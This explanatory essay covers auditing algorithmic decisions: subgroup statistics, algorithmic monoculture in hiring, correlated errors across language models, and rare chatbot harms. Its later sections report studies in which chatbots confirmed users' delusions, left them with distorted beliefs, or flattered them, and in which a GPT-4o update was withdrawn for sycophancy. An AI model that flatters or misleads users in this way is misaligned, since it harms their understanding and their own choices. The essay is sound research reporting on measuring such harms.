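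With 1,024 groups, even 30,000 applicants would give an average of only 29 per group, and many groups would have almost none. Testing every group at the usual 5% level would also produce about 51 false alarms, even if the software were perfectly fair. To limit false alarms, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses a standard correction that divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,024 tests and 30 people in a group, a rate would then have to differ from 50% by roughly 37 points to count as significant. An auditor who tests every group this way would miss all but the most extreme gaps, while testing only a few groups would leave the rest unchecked.

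*MOTOR* (2023) compares a new model, which predicts when medical events will happen to patients, with an older method on a measure similar to the AUC. The new model scored 0.062 higher among white patients, with an interval of 0.054 to 0.070. It scored 0.022 lower among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, but the interval ran from −0.209 to 0.171, so the new model might be far worse or far better for them than the older method.

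Some metrics are biased as well as imprecise in small groups. The most common measure of calibration sorts people by predicted risk and averages the gaps between predicted and actual rates. Chance alone produces bigger gaps when there are fewer people, which can make a minority group look badly served. *meval* (2025) warns that the measure can differ between groups of different sizes even if the model is equally well calibrated for both.

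Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) devised a procedure to make estimates for small groups more precise. Borrowing information from other patients can help with this, but the auditor must then assume that the small group resembles them in some respect, and that resemblance may be what is in doubt. An auditor can at least report how large a gap she could have missed. Saying that she found no gap but would have missed any under 20 points is much more useful than reporting a pass. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical models, flags groups that are too small to test and reports the smallest gap that the data could have revealed.

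### When groups differ in underlying risk

Even when the auditor has plenty of data, a large gap between subgroups may not come from a flaw in the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model usually scores differently in groups whose members differ in risk.

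A hypothetical model assigns every patient their true risk, which is either 60% or 20%, and flags those at 60%. Each group has 100 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 60% risk (flagged) | 50 | 20 |
| Patients at 20% risk (not flagged) | 50 | 80 |
| Ill patients | 40 | 28 |
| Ill patients flagged | 30 (75%) | 12 (43%) |

The model seems to serve group B much worse, although the same risk leads to the same decision in both groups and no model with the same information could predict better. If the hospital lowered the threshold for group B to close the gap, it would treat patients at 20% risk in group B but not in the other group.

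An auditor can correct for this by reweighting the patients before comparing the groups. If each flagged patient in group B counts 2.5 times and each of the others in that group counts 0.625 times, group B has the same mix of risks as group A, and its sensitivity is also 75%.

That works here because the groups differ only in how many patients are at each level of risk. In another case that Pfohl and colleagues consider, a disease is more common in one group but produces the same symptoms in both. A model that isn't given patients' groups will have the same sensitivity in each, but its predicted risks will be too low for one group and too high for the other. Giving the model each patient's group corrects the predicted risks but makes the sensitivities differ. Which figures should match therefore depends on why the groups differ, and the auditor has to learn that from outside the data.

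A published table for *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* is easy to misread in this way. The model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.12 for all patients and 0.20 for those with severe kidney disease. But 17% of all visits led to an admission, compared with 42% of visits by the kidney patients, and outcomes are harder to predict when they are closer to evenly split. Predicting each group's average admission rate for every visit would have scored 0.14 overall and 0.24 for the kidney patients, so the model reduced the error by a similar proportion in both cases.

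This explanation is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, Pfohl and colleagues warn that adjusted comparisons can be invalid if the data misrepresent the people they describe. The hospital risk score, for example, passed a comparison of patients with equal scores as long as the outcome was cost. Second, the 16 ill patients in group B whom the model missed may have been harmed even if their group was not treated unfairly.

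### Treating similar people alike

If groups are the problem, an auditor might try to do without them. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed *individual fairness*, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. Write D(x) for applicant x's chance of selection and d(x, y) for how different applicants x and y are for the purpose at hand. The system is individually fair if, for every pair,

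|D(x) − D(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

If two nurses are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Because the condition applies to every pair, averaging cannot hide how any group is treated, however small.

The difficulty is choosing d, the measure of how different two people are. Someone has to decide whether five years on a ward is close to a master's degree, and whether a gap in employment counts at all. If d counts a scanned licence as very different from a typed one, the software may reject the nurse and still be fair by this definition. A program can learn d, as *A New Trained Supervised Method for Calculating Patient Similarity* (2026) does for patients, but a measure learned from past records can reproduce whatever was wrong with them. The condition also limits only how differently the system treats people, so software that rejected every nurse would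 satisfy it.

### The group behind a personal risk

An audit could also check whether the system got each person's own risk right, but that risk depends on which group the person is placed in. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The ten women with a predicted risk of 20% are among 50 patients with that prediction. Of all 50 patients, 20% are ill, but of the ten women, 60% are. If three of the ten women smoke and one of those three is ill, the risk for a woman who smokes would be 33%. With enough detail, each woman is the only member of her class, and the rate is either 0% or 100%.

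The narrowest subgroup doesn't necessarily give the best prediction. *A General Mixture Loss Function to Optimize a Personalized Predictive Model* (2026) studies models that base a patient's prediction on the patients most similar to her. In one simulated dataset, using a larger number of similar patients improved the model's ability to separate ill from healthy patients up to a point, then reduced it. A developer can choose the number that predicts best on average, but that doesn't make the prediction a patient's true risk. The statistician Philip Dawid compared many accounts of individual risk and concluded that the concept remains elusive.

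Many metrics that look individual are group metrics with finer groups. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) gives each patient an AUC by weighting other patients. With equal weights, it is the ordinary AUC. The method is still useful. When applied to a tool for predicting heart disease, it divided patients into one half with an AUC of 0.88 and another with 0.78. But a patient's AUC measures how well the tool ranks other people. Her squared error does concern only her, but if she fell ill after the model gave her a 20% risk, the error doesn't show that the prediction was bad, because one in five people with that risk should fall ill.

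An auditor can learn more about one person by examining how the system handles her file. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) measures how often a patient's recommendation changes when developers retrain the model. Models with similar overall performance can differ substantially in how often this happens. If a patient's recommendation flips in four retrainings out of ten, it depends partly on luck, and an auditor can establish that without finding similar patients. But the auditor can't tell from the flip rate which recommendation was right.

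The auditor could type in the rejected nurse's licence details and run the software again. If it now selects her for an interview, the file format caused her rejection, regardless of what happened to other applicants. But the auditor would first have to suspect the file format, and no breakdown by race or sex would have given the auditor a reason to.

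## When harm gathers in certain jobs and on certain people

After the hospital's software rejects her, the nurse with the scanned licence can apply elsewhere. That helps only if the next hospital's software doesn't make the same mistake, and an audit of the first hospital can't show whether it will.

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the decisions are independent, like ten coin tosses, the chance that all ten reject a particular person is 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. If the employers use identical software, all ten reject the same half of the applicants. In both cases, an auditor who examines the employers one at a time will find a 50% rejection rate.

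*Systemic rejection* means that every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them. One possible cause is *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies consider the same ten excellent candidates and each wrongly rejects two, an error rate of 20%. If all three companies reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If they reject six different people, each of the six loses one offer but still has two. Getting one offer instead of none usually matters far more than getting three instead of two.

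Harm can also gather in certain jobs, when software treats a group badly for some positions and well for others. A study of one hiring vendor found both patterns.

### Adverse impact position by position

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by how they play online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

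Applicants play 12 or 16 games that are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1. Applicants who score above 0.5 are recommended, and on average 58.2% do. The company tries to remove bias from every model. Its own researchers had earlier reported no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny, but they had pooled all the positions in their analysis.

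Bommasani and colleagues first repeated the pooled calculation. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90, which passed comfortably. They then tested each position separately, counting it as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
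|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on race, not of all 1,746. Without the correction for multiple tests, it would be 17.6%. Those 82 positions received over a quarter of Black applicants' applications, partly because a gap is easier to detect statistically when many people apply.

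If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications. That implies an average gap of 29 percentage points. Pooling the positions hid this gap, as it did for the vendor with two jobs in the earlier example. Grouping them by type of occupation still hid nearly all of it, since only architecture and engineering had a ratio below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants.

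The study's tables also give an overall impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants, which doesn't match the 0.90 from the pooled rates. The lower figure is apparently an average of the ratios at individual positions, each calculated against that position's most selected group. White applicants get 0.962 by this method, although they have the highest pooled rate and would get 1 in the usual calculation. Suppose one position recommends 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and another of the same size does the reverse. The pooled ratio is 1, but each group's ratios are 1 and 0.83, which average 0.92. Chance lowers the average further, because at a position with few applicants one group will usually have a higher rate by luck. Both 0.839 and 0.90 are above 0.8, so an auditor relying on either figure would have missed the 82 positions.

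### Rejection from every position

To study systemic rejection, Bommasani and colleagues grouped people by the number of positions they had applied to and counted how many had received no recommendation at all. Some people would get none by bad luck, so the researchers compared the count with a baseline of independence. If the positions a person applied to recommend shares s₁, s₂, …, s_k of their applicants, the baseline chance of systemic rejection is

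(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k),

averaged over everyone who applied to k positions. This is the rate at which k different people, each applying to one of the positions, would all fail.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. The figure would have been about 3% if each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received none, compared with about 1 in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. (The study's own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, so it will differ somewhat.) That 4% is only about 21 people, since 522 applied to exactly ten positions. But the finding doesn't depend on them, because more than 35,000 people applied to four positions, and the observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications the researchers tested.

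Sometimes the cause was a shared model. Forty-two models served positions at more than one company, so a person who failed at one was certain to fail at the others. More often, different models scored the same gameplay from an applicant. Applicants can take the games only once every 330 days, so one bad session can count against them at every client for most of a year.

For comparison, the researchers used a study by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The independence baseline fitted those results well. Among invented applicants with four applications, 28.9% got no reply from any employer, compared with the 33.3% the baseline predicted. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be a feature of centralised algorithmic screening.

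That comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline's team designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so ten human recruiters working separately would presumably also turn down some of the same people. The résumés sent to different companies were not identical either, so the researchers had to decide which ones to treat as the same person. The pymetrics results show that rejections were concentrated on certain people, but not how much of this the software caused.

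### Applying more widely

To find out whether people rejected everywhere could have been recommended for other jobs, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its other models. This was possible because the software always produces the same result from the same gameplay. The usable results covered 939 people and 495 models, and each person was recommended by at least 52 models.

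Nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also built a more realistic list for each person. They found everyone who had been assessed by at least one of the same models as that person, then listed every model that had assessed anyone in that group. These lists averaged 145 models. When the researchers drew positions at random from them, people needed 25 applications before the rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

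The figure of 25 is an average over people. For the applicant recommended by only 52 of the 495 models, there is about a one in three chance that ten models chosen at random would all reject them, and about a 6% chance that 25 would. A recommendation also only gets an application to a human recruiter, so the applicant would need to send many more applications to get a job.

About 60% of the study's applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they therefore undercounted adverse impact. That is plausible for the totals, but the ratio for a particular position could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't. The data also come from one vendor with an unusual method, and software that reads résumés may behave differently.

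The researchers also treated "not recommended" as a rejection without seeing what employers did next. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, more than most recruiters could read, but some clients divided the scores into more than two bands. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't say whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

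### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A market with several vendors may protect people little better than one with a single vendor if the vendors' systems fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means no clustering beyond chance. The ten identical employers from the start of this section would get 0.5 ÷ 0.5^10 = 512. In the paper's experiments, models that shared training data failed the same people more often. Building on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it to each task.

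Toups and colleagues then tested commercial products for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of a text, with three competing products on each of eleven datasets. On all eleven, the products failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In one speech dataset, their error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If those errors were independent, all three products would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

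Improving a product did little for the people whom every product got wrong. When one product improved from one year to the next, cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but only about 10% of those it did fix. Most of the benefit went to people who could already have switched to a product that worked.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

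They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, whereas 0.3% would have got none if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job.

Newer studies mostly agree that the errors overlap, but they differ on how much.

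- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used language models to judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42. Between a leading model and an open-weight one (a model that anyone can download), it was only 0.07.
- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions. A standard calculation from the average correlation between pairs predicted between 0.1% and 0.5%.
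- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) put the correlation between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini at 0.77, across 568 questions. Part of that is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

The second result matters most to someone looking for work. An average correlation is another aggregate indicator, so it can be moderate even when every model fails on the same small group of cases.

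Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, studied where agreement among models comes from. They asked ten open-weight models to choose which of two invented applicants to call back, and varied one applicant's name and graduation date. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If each model's result were an independent coin toss, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The rate was 5.6% before post-training, the training stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and 17.3% after it.

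Bone and colleagues attribute most of the rise to an improvement in the models, which gave more weight to skills and qualifications after post-training and so agreed more about which applicant was better. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Each applicant faced only one rival, so these rates don't show how many people would be shut out of a real job market, where the competition changes from one vacancy to the next.

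### How much agreement to expect

The models in that experiment agreed partly for a good reason, which is a problem for any measure that compares their agreement with what independence would predict. Models tend to fail on the same hard questions even if they have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, this time allowing for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

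The correction can also hide a real problem, because the analyst has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model fails a question because of a flaw they share, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models on their own, the models seemed uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

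Toups and colleagues chose independence as their baseline for a related reason. What is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person, and they had no trouble labelling a sample of the faces that all three products got wrong. In the nurse's case, the obvious comparison is a human reader, since a clerk would have no difficulty with a scanned licence that might be hard for software to read. An auditor can count the people rejected everywhere without a baseline, but needs one to say how many of those rejections come from shared software.

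Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether the count matters much in hiring. They point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm, though sharing one changes who the ten are. If the first employer hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on down the list.

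Even when employers rank candidates differently, the same person can miss out year after year. Suppose one employer ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. They hire A and C, and B gets nothing. If both rankings reverse the next year, B still gets nothing. In simulations where each firm had one place to fill, Kim and colleagues even found that a shared model had an advantage for applicants. The people it favoured received several offers and could take the job they liked best. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in one theoretical model of a hiring market.

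This is a good objection to treating a high rate of systemic rejection as a measure of unemployment, but it works only where the number of places is fixed. A bank can often lend to one more reliable borrower without turning another away, and a speech recogniser that learns to understand one person's accent takes nothing from anyone else. In those settings, fewer systemic failures mean fewer people shut out. Even in hiring, it matters who the ten are if software leaves them out by mistake. Hedden and Raghavan themselves accept that several different algorithms bring more information to a market than one equally good algorithm, and so can pick better candidates overall.

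### Measuring across employers

An employer can't detect systemic rejection in its own records, because it doesn't know where else its applicants applied. Regulators usually can't either. The annual staff reports that large American employers file contain only anonymous totals, so nobody can use them to track a person across employers. Vendors hold records that can be used this way, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain them, or that legislators require vendors to give researchers access. They also want auditors to calculate impact ratios for each position, whereas the official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to combine positions and even employers.

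Auditing each position separately would have revealed the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, but it would not show which people were rejected everywhere they applied. To find them, an auditor has to link each person's applications, which creates a detailed and sensitive record of their job search.

### Using more varied models

If shared errors come from shared software, employers could use different software. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms build their own post-training data instead of all using the same public sets. The results from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggest that mixing leading and open-weight models would help more than mixing brands of leading model. But a less similar model may also be less accurate. In the simulated job market, firms hired the best-qualified applicants most reliably when they used the latest models, even though those models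 agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when a developer with a single dataset can produce several accurate models that don't all fail the same person. They distinguish two causes of failure:

1. *Chance in the training process.* Most programs make random choices as they learn, and a different set of choices might have given this person the right answer. Retraining on the same data then helps. For certain learning methods, the researchers prove that the probability of every model failing the person shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows.
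2. *A gap in the data.* If the dataset contains nobody like this person, every model trained on it may fail them, however many the developer produces.

Only more data will help with the second cause. If a kind of qualified applicant makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of n people will include none of them with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none, and the developer needs about 4,600 people to reduce that chance to 1%. If the training data contained no scanned licences, ten retrained models might all reject the nurse, and each could still be highly accurate overall.

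### Drawing lots near the cut-off

A more controversial remedy is to make some decisions at random. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one would have a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. Always giving it to the first patient treats the second as having no claim. Broome would hold a lottery in which the patient with the stronger claim gets a better chance.

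Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery. With 1,000 applicants for 250 places, the 125 with the highest scores would get in automatically. A weighted lottery among the next 250 would fill the other 125 places. If each employer runs its own draw, a person just below the cut-off everywhere has a new chance with each employer.

A lottery will sometimes pass over a better candidate for a worse one. In simulations with normally distributed claims, the limited lottery reduced the expected share of suitable people among those selected by about 2%, but it also reduced systemic rejection by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers. The researchers also tested it on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to find people who would stay out of work for at least a year. There, it reduced the expected share of suitable people by 0.8%.

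They argue that even this loss may be smaller than it looks, because the scores are so uncertain. Without a lottery, only about 63% of the people selected in the Swiss data stayed unemployed for a year. In another version, the researchers retrained a model 11 times on random halves of the data. People whom every retrained model selected got a place, and the rest entered a lottery weighted by how many of the models had selected them. With one type of model, almost a third of the places went by lottery, and the share of correct selections fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

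Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires any of this. They argue that candidates for a job are not equally qualified and that perhaps the job should go to the best one. They add that even if two candidates ideally deserved chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first would come closer to that ideal than tossing a coin. This is a fair objection to an even lottery and to relying on accidental differences between employers' software, but it is weaker against a weighted lottery, which could give the two candidates exactly those chances.

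A lottery near the cut-off doesn't help someone whose score is far too low because of an error. Jain and colleagues tested a separate draw for people unlike most others in the data, but it shared out only the few places that group would have won anyway. Their figures imply that each person in the draw had a 1% to 4% chance of a place, while a quarter of all applicants got one. The researchers also rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant on the facts of the case and not against other defendants.

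Employers who buy from the same vendor would need to make sure it runs a separate draw for each of them. If it reused one draw, the same people would lose at every employer.

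## Rare harms spread thinly over many people

An auditor who links people's applications across employers can find those whom every employer rejected, because the same people recur among the rejections. Other harms leave no such pattern. If software harms one patient at each of ten clinics, no clinic or group of patients stands out.

Suppose the clinics in a region start using software to sort patients' messages by urgency, and it sometimes puts an urgent message at the bottom of the queue. The region normally has 100 serious events a year, such as emergency admissions that an earlier appointment would have prevented. This year the software causes ten more.

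### Ten extra events

Even without the software, the count would vary around 100 from year to year. When events happen independently, the standard deviation of the count is about the square root of its expected value, so here it is about 10. Chance alone produces 110 or more events in about one year in six.

An auditor using the usual 5% test would raise an alarm when the count is about 20 above normal (1.96 × 10). With ten extra events the average rises to 110, and the count reaches 120 less than one year in five. For an 80% chance of an alarm, the average has to be a further 0.84 standard deviations above the alarm line:

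(1.96 + 0.84) × 10 = 28 extra events.

The exact number is slightly higher, because larger counts also vary more.

Now suppose all ten extra events happen at one clinic that averages one event a year. The chance of 11 or more events there in a year would normally be about 1 in 100 million, so even an auditor who checks hundreds of clinics can rule out luck.

The difference also affects what a patient can prove. If the software caused 10 of the region's 110 events, the chance that it caused any particular one is 9%. If it caused 10 of the 11 events at the single clinic, the chance is 91%. A patient in the regional case would therefore struggle to show that the software had harmed her, even if everyone agreed that it had caused 10 events.

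More data makes the harm easier to detect, but the improvement is slow. The number of extra events grows in proportion to the years of data, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that time. If the software caused ten extra events a year, an audit would need about eight years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting them, and by then the software would have harmed about 80 people. Pooling data from eight similar regions would give the same chance of detection in one year.

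Either way, the auditor must know the expected number accurately. If better record-keeping also raises the count by 10%, counting alone can't separate the two causes, however long she waits. Searching for clusters, as with the mortgage decisions, won't help because ten events at ten clinics don't form a cluster. She would have to read the files and check where the software put each patient's message.

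### What a clean test allows

Developers can also test a system before release. Suppose a tester gives a chatbot 10,000 prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5% when

p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000.

This is the *rule of three*: after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. In September 2026, OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion. If each of them had one comparable exposure a week, the clean test would still allow failures affecting up to

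1.2 billion × 0.0003 = 360,000 people a week.

The true number could be zero. The calculation gives only an upper limit, and it depends on several assumptions:

- The tester drew the prompts at random from the situations that users actually bring to the chatbot. A test of arithmetic questions says nothing about conversations with someone in crisis.
- The results are independent. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 questions may be worth little more than 100 tests.
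- The tester recognised every failure. If she would have noticed only half of them, the limit doubles.
- Each user has one exposure. With ten each, there could be 3.6 million failures a week, affecting 3.6 million people once or far fewer people many times. For a subject that most users never raise, the total would be much smaller.

Bringing the limit down to one in a million would take 3 million clean tests.

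Testing only one answer per prompt can also mislead, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that many requests a model handles safely at first get a harmful answer at least once in thousands of attempts. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Their method estimates this probability with far fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside auditors of commercial chatbots seldom have.

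### Counting people in distress

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer can look for trouble in real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these estimates in October 2025:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

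ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the shares in the middle column amount to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people a week, with some overlap. The shares of messages are much smaller because people in crisis also send ordinary messages. The message figure for suicide also uses a broader definition that includes implicit signs. A company that published only the last column would make the problem look several times smaller.

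None of these figures measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any group of 800 million people includes many in crisis, with or without a chatbot. ChatGPT may have made matters worse for one of them, persuaded another to ring a helpline and made no difference to a third. Measuring harm would again require comparing ChatGPT with a stated alternative, such as a chatbot that gave the reply clinicians recommend.

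OpenAI also graded the replies, which comes closer to measuring harm. On more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, chosen for their difficulty, the updated model followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of the guidelines on this subject became 65% less common in real use. But it didn't give the starting rate, so readers can't work out how many people the improvement affected. The standard for a good reply is also uncertain, because the clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

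The counts are sensitive to small detector errors because the signs are so rare. Suppose 500 in a million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 400 of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users. It flags about 1,400 people, so the reported share is 0.14%, although the true share is 0.05%. If the developer reduces the false alarms to 1 in 10,000, the reported share falls to 0.05%, even though no user's condition has changed. OpenAI warns of this problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

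### Conversations that mislead people

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, has looked more directly for effects on users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

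The researchers mostly measured the potential for such effects, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. They also searched for signs that a distortion had actually taken hold:

| What the conversation suggested | Share of conversations | 95% confidence interval | Number per 100 million conversations |
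|---|---|---|---|
| The user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 0.045% to 0.052% | 48,000 |
| The user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 0.016% to 0.021% | 18,000 |

Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it. These actions are much closer to evidence of harm than a count of people in distress. But the study has no comparison group, and someone who came to believe in a conspiracy with Claude's encouragement might have done so without it.

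Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since few people come back to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. That is plausible, but errors by the rating model could also have made the measured rates too high. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 5,000 harmless conversations, those mistakes would account for 0.02 percentage points of the 0.048%. The confidence intervals cover only sampling error. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of the human rating, but a one-step error can still turn "moderate" into "severe".

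The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations. If more programmers signed up, the overall rate would fall even if nothing improved for people asking about relationships.

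A separate sample held more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only where users had apparently acted or made judgements against their own values, and many of those users expressed regret. An auditor who used satisfaction as a proxy for benefit would therefore count many misled users as successes. (OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it flattered users too much.)

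In the same sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, partly because the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed.

### Measuring the worst cases

Harm this rare barely changes an average, so an auditor may prefer to measure the *tail*, the small share of cases with the worst results. Suppose she scores 1,000 conversations with each of two chatbots for harm, from 0 to 100. Every conversation with the first chatbot scores 2, while 990 with the second score 1 and ten score 91.

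| Measure | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Worst case | 2 | 91 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 2 | 91 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 2 | 19 |

The second chatbot looks slightly better on average but far worse on the other measures. Financial analysts call an average over the worst few per cent *conditional value at risk*.

The worst case tends to get worse as the auditor examines more conversations, so she can't fairly compare a large audit with a small one. An average over the worst 5% dilutes a harm that affects only 1%. For something as rare as the false beliefs in Anthropic's study, about 19 in 20 conversations in even the worst 1% would be free of the problem. A narrower cut-off leaves very few conversations to average. A good tail score also doesn't mean less harm overall, because a system that harms everyone a little may still score well. For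 example, the first chatbot's scores add up to 2,000 and the second's to 1,900.

### Forecasting failures from a small test

Some failures are serious enough that the worst case is the one that counts, such as giving someone working instructions for a dangerous chemical. The difficulty is that the worst case among billions of prompts probably won't appear in a test of 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict it from the near misses:

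1. For each test prompt, they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is often tiny but above zero.
2. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line.
4. They extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

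Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from six to three. On the straight line, each further tenfold increase in prompts halves it again, to 1.5 for 10,000 prompts (about 1 in 32) and 0.75 for 100,000 (about 1 in 6). So a test can give warning of a prompt that often produces the behaviour, even if the model almost certainly never produced it during the test.

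When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for spotting a problem early, but the margin is wide. If the forecast is 1 in 1,000, the true value could be 1 in 100. Their largest deployments were also only about a thousand times the size of the test.

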